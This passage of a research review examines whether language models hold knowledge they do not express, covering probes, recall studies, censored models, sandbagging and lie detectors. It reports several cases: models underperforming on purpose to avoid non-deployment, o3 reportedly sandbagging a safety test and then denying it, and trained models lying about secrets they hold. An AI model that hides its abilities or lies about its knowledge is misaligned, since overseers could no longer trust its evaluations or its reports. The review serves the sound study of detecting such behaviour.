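On average over ten datasets and five models, this probe was right 71.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the model gave the higher probability was right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after Burns and colleagues adjusted the cut-off so that each answer was chosen equally often. A probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%. They also tested the models with wrongly answered questions placed before each new question. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of the probe on its activations did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

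However, the formula doesn't refer to truth, so any feature that takes opposite values on the two versions will minimise it, including whether an answer agrees with popular opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) objects that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction may not be the knowledge researchers want. The method also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored whichever reading was more accurate.

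*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) used an answer key and studied free-form answers. Its probes detected errors best at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the probes' AUROC was 0.85 at those tokens and 0.71 at the last token of the response. The best measure based on token probabilities reached 0.75.

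Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose on all three tasks they tried, and by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions. In one of these groups, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the right answer at least once. The way they formed the groups explains part of these large gains. If the same wrong answer makes up half the samples, choosing the most frequent answer will fail almost by definition, so any other method is compared with a low baseline.

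### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) turned the comparison of candidates into a formal definition in *Inside-Out*. A scoring method assigns a number to each candidate answer. The model's knowledge of a fact, according to that method, is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

The candidates are every plausible answer of the right type, such as every city for a question about a capital, including different wordings of the correct answer. The full definition also averages K over different phrasings of the question. For a single phrasing, K is the AUROC within one question, except that a tie counts as a failure rather than half a success.

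Scoring methods are external if they use only the model's output probabilities, and internal if they can also use its activations. A model has **hidden knowledge** of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

Gekhman and colleagues, for example, asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

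| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with the fourth, "BMW Group", and it ranks "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1, which Gekhman and colleagues call full or perfect knowledge.

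"Perfect" describes only the ranking. The probe gave even its top candidate less than a 50% chance of being correct, and it scored "Volvo" and "BMW Group" almost the same. A high K below 1 can also leave many wrong answers ranked above the right one. With 200 wrong candidates and one correct one, a K of 0.95 leaves ten.

### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions, which asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Such questions have many possible answers, so guessing rarely succeeds. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. If the model had not produced the correct answer, they added it from their database, which happened for 64% of questions. Another language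 model graded the candidates, and manual checks put its accuracy above 99%. Exact text matching would have missed most of the correct answers.

The study compared a linear probe with three external methods: the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The probe had the highest average K in all twelve combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external method (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external method, so the models could verify some answers that they were unlikely to generate.

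For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never generated the correct answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong candidate. This is unlikely to be luck. The three models gave roughly 315,000 different answers to the spouse questions, or more than 200 per question, so a random ranking would put the correct answer first less than once in 200 attempts.

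Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the probe could improve the models' answers by choosing among the samples. The table shows average accuracy over the three models.

| Way of choosing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sampled answer | 22.0% |
| Sampled answer with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Sampled answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
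| Highest probe score after adding the correct answer | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe improved on greedy decoding by 12% in relative terms, or 2.5 percentage points. Adding the correct answer to the candidates would have brought the improvement to 52%. The additional 40% is unattainable in practice because the model never generates those answers, so the probe cannot select them.

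These gains are small given the differences in K. Gemma had the largest gap in K, but choosing by the probe raised its accuracy only from 22.7% to 23.7%. Most of the pairs that determine K don't involve the top-ranked candidate, so a method can order the list much better and still pick the same answer. The samples contained a correct answer for 44.3% of questions, but the probe picked one for little more than half of those. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the correct answers the probe missed were lucky guesses, which the model had no way to recognise.

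### What the probe may have learned

A probe learns from an answer key, so some of its skill might come from that training rather than from the model. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions of the same four types and removed any that overlapped with the test. For questions about spouses, they also ensured that no one in a training question was the answer to a test question. A linear probe could hardly store facts about the test questions, and halving the training data made little difference to its performance.

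A probe trained on a model's right and wrong answers to different questions may learn which questions the model can handle. Gekhman and colleagues also guarded against this by using only training questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and by pairing each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question. The probe then had to learn what distinguishes the two answers.

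The probe's correct training example was always the model's greedy answer, and the wrong one came from sampling at temperature 2, which produces many unusual outputs. The probe could therefore have learned to favour probable answers, or answers that look like ordinary names. A preference for probable answers can't explain the 9%, because an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples has a low probability. But a preference for ordinary-looking names might contribute to it, because the added answer is a clean database entry, while some of the other candidates are odd variants such as "BMW engines".

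One way to test this would be to add a wrong database entry, such as the correct answer to another question, and count how often the probe ranks it first. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* used this safeguard in a task where a model had to check the final position of an ant on a grid. Each wrong position was the correct answer to another problem, so a probe that saw only the candidate position did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). The paper's logic task lacked this safeguard. A probe judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises with an AUROC of 0.96, but it still reached 0.82 when the premises were missing, so much of its apparent skill at logic was sensitivity to how plausible the conclusion sounded.

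Ranking candidates makes it harder to mistake recall for truth, the weakness that Cheang and colleagues found in error detection. The wrong candidates come from the model itself, so they include answers that it strongly associates with the question, such as "BMW" for B58. But a good ranking might still depend on what Ashuach and colleagues call public information. If a probe on another model's activations ranked the candidates equally well, the result would be little evidence of what this model had stored.

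Orgad and colleagues also found that probes trained on one dataset rarely detected errors in another better than token probabilities did, unless the two tasks needed similar skills. They conclude that models have several separate signals of truth, each tied to a kind of task. A probe for authors and record labels may therefore reveal whether a model knows such facts without being a general detector of what it knows.

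### Which outputs count as expression

Hidden knowledge is defined as knowledge beyond what any external method shows, but a study can test only a few such methods. Testing more of them can shrink the measured gap but not widen it. P(True) accounts for most of the difference between Llama and the other models, because the probe's lead over the two other external methods was considerably larger. The comparison also favoured the probe because it learned from 4,000 graded answers, while the external methods learned from none. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same answers using only output probabilities.

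*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* shows that a model's output scores can contain much of the knowledge missing from its answers. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time, for an accuracy of 50%. A probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.96. The difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" alone had an AUROC of 0.89. This difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it never fell below zero, which is why the model always answered "YES".

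In signal detection terms, the model had good evidence but an extremely biased criterion, or cut-off. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy to 81% without changing the model. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mostly because the examples moved the scores back towards the cut-off. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the score difference shrank from 0.076 to 0.008. The paper concludes that most of what researchers have called hidden knowledge is already present in the outputs.

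That conclusion does not extend to *Inside-Out*. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a misplaced cut-off cannot lower it. P(True) is essentially the same kind of score difference that worked well in the logic task, yet the probe outperformed it. The two studies also tested different abilities, since the logic task required a model to check a conclusion against premises in the prompt, while *Inside-Out* required it to recall facts such as an obscure record label. Together, the studies suggest that a probe reveals hidden knowledge only if it ranks answers better than the model's own output scores do, which is a stricter standard than outperforming the model's answers.

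Ranking an answer first is a form of recognition, which is usually easier than recall. Davidson and colleagues consider two people who disagree about one of the basketball scores, where one is right and each asks GPT-5.4 to check their own score. They calculate that the model accepts the correct score and rejects the other in about 70% of cases, accepts both in 10% and rejects both in 18%. The 70% is a version of K that counts ties as failures, and the model reaches it although it could produce only half of the scores. In the 9% of cases in *Inside-Out*, someone who already had the answer supplied it, so the probe's success shows that the model has information about the answer, but not that any procedure could get the model to produce it.

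### Missing facts and failed recall

Studies from 2026 have examined the same question using only the model's behaviour, by changing the prompt and seeing which facts appear. Some apparent gaps in knowledge disappear with little effort. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before additional training but incorrectly afterwards, as judged by exact text matching. In 77.3% of cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer. A prompt with four examples recovered 90% of the lost answers.

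Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to the point where the answer appears and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about it. A model passed if more than half of its gradable responses to either task were correct. To count as knowing the fact, it had to pass four questions without the article, two in the direction of the original text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

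By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Popularity mattered far more for recall than for storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% from the least visited. Calderon and colleagues infer that what looks like hidden knowledge may be ordinary knowledge that a model can recall only in some contexts.

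The difference between the two tests exaggerates the gap. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. If it had a 90% chance of passing each task, independently, it would appear to have stored 99% of the facts and to know only 66%, even though all the tasks were equally hard. Results for the same fact are surely not independent, so the real distortion is smaller. GPT-5 still failed to recall about 17% of stored facts when only the questions in the original direction counted. The article text may also give the model clues to the answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that the model could guess.

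Their comparison of recall and recognition does not have this problem. Most models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer. With multiple-choice options, reverse questions were no harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Because the options help equally in both directions, guessing can't explain why the difference disappeared. The models had apparently learned the link between the band and the club but could not always recall it in reverse.

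### What reasoning recovers

If a model has stored a fact but cannot recall it directly, more computation might help. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of such facts in reasoning models, compared with at most 20% of the facts the models had not stored. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models still failed to recall 11% to 12% of all the facts.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this share for every model on both sets of questions, in some cases nearly doubling it. One set covered the same four relations as *Inside-Out*. Reasoning therefore produced correct answers that repeated sampling without it rarely or never produced, even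 though most of the questions required no chain of inference.

Part of the benefit did not depend on what the model wrote. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the model was using the extra tokens for computation. On the first set, adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens stopped helping and then lowered accuracy.

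The rest came from recalling related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the remaining facts in a prompt with reasoning switched off. Gemini again answered correctly. It named the seventh king when the prompt contained filler of the same length instead.

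Recalling facts before answering can also mislead a model. On the questions that included the four relations, 71.1% of answers were correct when all the recalled facts were true, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

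Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, found that more reasoning effort did not improve the recall of facts. Their result may be compatible with those of the other two studies, because they compared levels of effort while the others compared reasoning with none. If most of the benefit comes from the first stretch of reasoning, as the filler experiment suggests, going from low to high effort would add little. Recalling related facts may also help less with their questions. Listing earlier kings helps a model recall the next one, but listing other results from a basketball season does little to help it recall the score of a particular game.

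## Whether the extra information is knowledge being withheld

Better prompts and more reasoning can bring out facts that a model did not give at first, but this alone doesn't mean that the model was withholding them. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and reports low confidence. Three different states could lie behind this answer:

- **A detected error.** Something in the model indicates that "Sydney" is probably wrong, but nothing in it favours "Canberra".
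- **An unreachable answer.** The model's activations favour "Canberra" over every other city, but no prompt gets the model to say it. *Inside-Out* may contain examples, since its probe sometimes ranked first an answer that Gekhman and colleagues never obtained in 1,000 samples.
- **A withheld answer.** The model says "Canberra" in some contexts and suppresses it in others, because of an instruction, an incentive or its training.

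Low confidence in "Sydney" is compatible with all three, but only a withheld answer is something the model could have said and didn't.

### From informative confidence to withholding

Someone who suspects withholding might argue that the model's confidence contains information its answers did not use, because the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than the answers predict. On this view, the model could have given better answers, and since it did not, it must have held them back.

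The first inference fails if the surplus comes from mixed difficulty, faulty grading or a biased criterion. The next depends on the question format. In the 100-question example, reversing the less confident answers would have raised the score, but there were only 50 of them, so they could have been unlucky guesses. If the model kept the same percentages over 1,000 questions, it would get 210 of 500 less confident answers right, and guessing would get so few right only about once in 5,000 attempts. Reliably doing worse than guessing at some confidence level therefore proves that the answers left information unused, and reversing the answers at that level would raise the score on new questions.

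With free-form questions, evidence that an answer is wrong doesn't identify a better one. If "Sydney" is wrong, the answer could still be any other city. Of the wrong answers that Gemma changed, only about a third became right.

The final step, inferring suppression from unused information, fails even with two options. Information can go unused because a cut-off is misplaced, as when Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to every logic question, because sampling is random, or because an evaluation finishes only after the model has answered. Nothing in these cases blocks a right answer that the model would otherwise have given. Similarly, the volunteers in the blind-insight experiments had no obvious reason to hide what they had learned about the grammar, yet they guessed wrong more often than chance.

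### Declining to answer

Models hold back answers when their confidence is low, but they can do so openly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, with four options each. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers then added a fifth option for declining and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. This time GPT-4o declined 56.6% and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly.

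These figures imply some withholding in the literal sense. GPT-4o answered 637 questions correctly the first time but attempted only 434 the second time, so it declined at least 203 questions it had previously got right. Some of those earlier answers were presumably lucky guesses. For the others, GPT-4o could produce the answer but withheld it under a prompt that encouraged it to decline. Anyone reading its replies could see that it had declined.

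In another stage, the researchers told GPT-4o to decline whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they set at eleven levels from 0% to 100%. They had already measured its confidence from the option probabilities in the run without a fifth option. Over the 11,000 trials, this measure was the strongest predictor of whether GPT-4o declined, with a standardised effect of 1.09, compared with 1.03 for the threshold. The effects of the question's difficulty, its wording and the availability of relevant outside information were all below 0.25. Confidence also predicted declining in the three other models the researchers analysed.

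GPT-4o did not follow the threshold exactly. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time even at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma 3 27B rarely declined when given the same instructions as GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. The wording of a prompt can therefore affect how much a model discloses, even if the model has no motive to hide anything.

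Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma's decisions to decline to answer drew on knowledge that was not reflected in its confidence. They used a linear probe to extract information about correctness from its activations, then removed what its token probabilities and verbal confidence already explained. The remaining information predicted when Gemma would decline with an AUROC of 0.51, which is chance level. They conclude that confidence drives these decisions, not "privileged access to answer correctness". The probe detected correct answers only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.59, so the test could have missed knowledge that a linear probe cannot find.

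### Answers that change with the context

If a model is withholding an answer, the answer should appear once the reason for withholding it is gone. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found a test case that was not created for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models often make false statements about these subjects but occasionally answer correctly.

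The researchers asked 90 such questions ten times each and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model. They counted a fact as disclosed if the ten answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. The smaller of two Qwen3 models disclosed 26% of the facts. It disclosed 73% after extra training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, which could not have taught it these facts.

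The censored models could also judge their own false answers. When the prompt presented an answer as another model's work, the Qwen3 models identified falsehoods nearly as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini did. Asking for a confession worked less well, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. These models both judged bad answers well and withheld knowledge, but the evidence of withholding is the increase in disclosed facts. Good judgement alone would not show it, because Gemma also rejected some of its wrong trivia answers without having the right ones.

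A change in context can also help a model recall a fact, which would look much like the model no longer withholding it. Calderon and colleagues brought out stored facts by supplying the text of the original article, and nothing suggests that the models had been suppressing those facts. Some methods that worked on the censored models, such as training on ordinary conversations or placing unrelated exchanges before the question, did not specifically encourage honesty. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that these methods impair a model's ability to hide information, but they might also improve recall or simply lead to longer answers that mention more facts. A useful control would be to try the same methods on equally obscure facts about uncontroversial subjects. If disclosure of those facts rose just as much, the case for suppression would be weaker.

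One study introduced the term "sandbagging" for deliberate underperformance on a test. Its prompt told models to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and the models gave more wrong answers. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object that this result fits a much more mundane hypothesis, that models tend to follow instructions. The experiment shows that a model can withhold an answer, but not that it tends to do so without being told to.

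Experiments with incentives are more informative because the model is not told to give wrong answers. In another experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research and read that its developers would not deploy it if it got more than 50% of the answers right. It scored lower than it did without this information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. However, the prompt still supplied both the goal and the reason to hide its ability.

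A changed answer may also reflect a changed belief or a learned reflex. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that some prompts seem to alter what a model treats as true, so a model that contradicts an earlier statement may be honest both times. They illustrate reflexes with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, a learned reflex is the more likely explanation. They recommend similar tests for models, in which researchers vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as a deliberate strategy would.

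### Scores below chance

Psychologists who assess possible feigning have a test that needs no access to a person's thoughts. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set every time, in more than ten trials. Someone who could not tell would be right about half the time, and the probability of ten wrong guesses in a row is

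(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

To be wrong so consistently, the suspect had to know which set was worth more.

On a longer test, a score can include some right answers and still be too low to be easily explained by guessing. Guessing on 100 two-choice questions produces 34 or fewer right answers only about one time in 1,000. Wrong answers are much more likely to come from guessing when each question has more options. The probability of ten wrong guesses in a row is 5.6% with four options and 35% with ten. For free-form questions, the chance score is close to zero, so a score cannot fall meaningfully below it.

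A below-chance score does more to support a suspicion of feigning than a higher score does to clear someone. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that laboratory studies detected 40% to 60% of people who were feigning and correctly cleared about 95% of those who were not. If 10 of 100 people are feigning and the test catches half of them, it flags 5 people who are feigning and, on average, 4.5 who are not. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false accusations but miss more feigning.

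A very low score can also have an innocent cause. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, a paper on hearing tests, notes that such a score may indicate a technical or procedural error. With a language model, the answer key might be reversed. The questions might also concern popular misconceptions, and a model that has learned them will score below chance even when it gives the answers it rates most likely. Researchers can check for this by asking the same questions after removing the model's suspected reason to hide what it knows. If the model then scores well above chance, it had the right answers available.

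Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested the below-chance logic on small language models and did not find the expected pattern.

In the coin test, the suspect's whole score was below chance, whereas in the puzzle of the 100 questions, the model's score was low only among its less confident answers. We infer that the suspect was hiding something partly because the task was easy and he had an obvious motive to fail, but we have no such background for the model's low score.

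### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can also train models to withhold information that the researchers already know, then test whether their methods find it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. Each model in the first family learned either to treat every user as a woman or to treat every user as a man. Models in the second gave hints about a secret word, and those in the third followed instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt. To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that required the information. The trained models did about as well as ordinary models given the secret in their prompt.

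The researchers then gave a smaller model, the auditor, various kinds of evidence and asked it to guess the secret. The most effective method was to write the first words of the tested model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let that model continue. This let the auditor find the user's gender or the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time, though it worked less well for the secret word. Reading the models' activations also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without activating the secret, so failing to find a secret in the activations does not mean the model lacks it.

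A model that denies something may no longer believe it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note that a model trained to say the sky is green might come to believe it, or might just learn to repeat the sentence. They surveyed seven families of published test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. If the models did not hold those beliefs, both the successes and failures of lie detectors on them are hard to interpret.

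They therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning, and kept only behaviour they could verify in that reasoning. One model treats the user as a woman. When it translates "I was very pleased" into French, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and chooses the feminine form "contente". When a user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it writes in its reasoning that it knows but should deny it, then replies that it has no information.

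Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, scoring each by the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest statements, where 0.5 is chance. The three detectors that use activations or token probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that a prompt had induced in the original models, but only 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 on the trained models. The fourth, a language model that read the trained models' reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that lie detectors may be useful alongside other evidence but cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

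It seems easier to detect whether a model recognizes a specific answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which examiners show a suspect a true detail of a crime among false ones and look for a stronger response to the true one. The adapted test reads a model's activations at each option of a multiple-choice question. When a prompt told eight models to answer against what they knew, the test identified the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models did not know the answer to, it did so 28% to 40% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Recognition stayed high in models trained to hide answers, but fell to the level seen on unknown questions after a procedure intended to remove the knowledge.

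The method shows whether a model has the answer, but strong recognition alone would not show whether the model is withholding that answer or cannot reach it. In both cases, the activations favour the right option while the model gives a different one. Dingeto separates concealment from erasure by testing whether a prompt, password or trigger can restore the ability without further training. Dingeto also limits the claim to models that have not been trained to defeat the method. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises the same concern about earlier work, which tested elicitation methods on models that were not built to resist them.

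Models trained to keep a secret could also help to interpret a confidence surplus. A researcher could measure the surplus on the same questions before and after this training. If it were the same size both times, the secret could not be its cause. An increase would suggest that withholding can raise the surplus, but it would not show that a surplus in another model has the same cause.

### Undisclosed knowledge and intent

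Undisclosed knowledge can be dangerous whether or not a model intends to hide it. Gekhman and colleagues point out that it might surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information. Dingeto worries about safety tests, because a developer may release a model on the grounds that it showed no dangerous ability. That decision is unsound if the model had the ability and did not use it, whatever the reason. Further training might also bring out answers that no current prompt can produce.

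A model that deliberately conceals what it knows would be more worrying, because it might also behave well only when it is being tested. Cywiński and colleagues cite a reported case in which OpenAI's o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. Cooney and colleagues argue that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment may require a model to be aware of its goal in many contexts. If so, evidence about the model's beliefs could be more useful than a few examples of its behaviour, since a single harmful action might be a mistake that is unlikely to recur.

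Summerfield and colleagues, who like Cooney and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, warn against reading intent into such behaviour. They compare research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were excited when the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the animal. The earlier researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and had not asked how often such combinations would occur by chance.

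Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, including missing control conditions and scenarios that encourage bad behaviour. They take the risk seriously and want better experiments for that reason. They think calling a model deceptive requires evidence that it misleads someone while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the facts. For Smith and colleagues to call deception strategic, the model must also act as it does because of the effect on someone else's beliefs.

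A confidence surplus falls well short of either standard. It may show that the model represents its answer as doubtful, but not that it represents the right answer, and it is not evidence of any effect on the user. The censored Qwen3 models come closer, since they state falsehoods about subjects they can also describe accurately. But they do this because their developers decided to censor those subjects, which explains the behaviour without assuming that the models have any purpose of their own.
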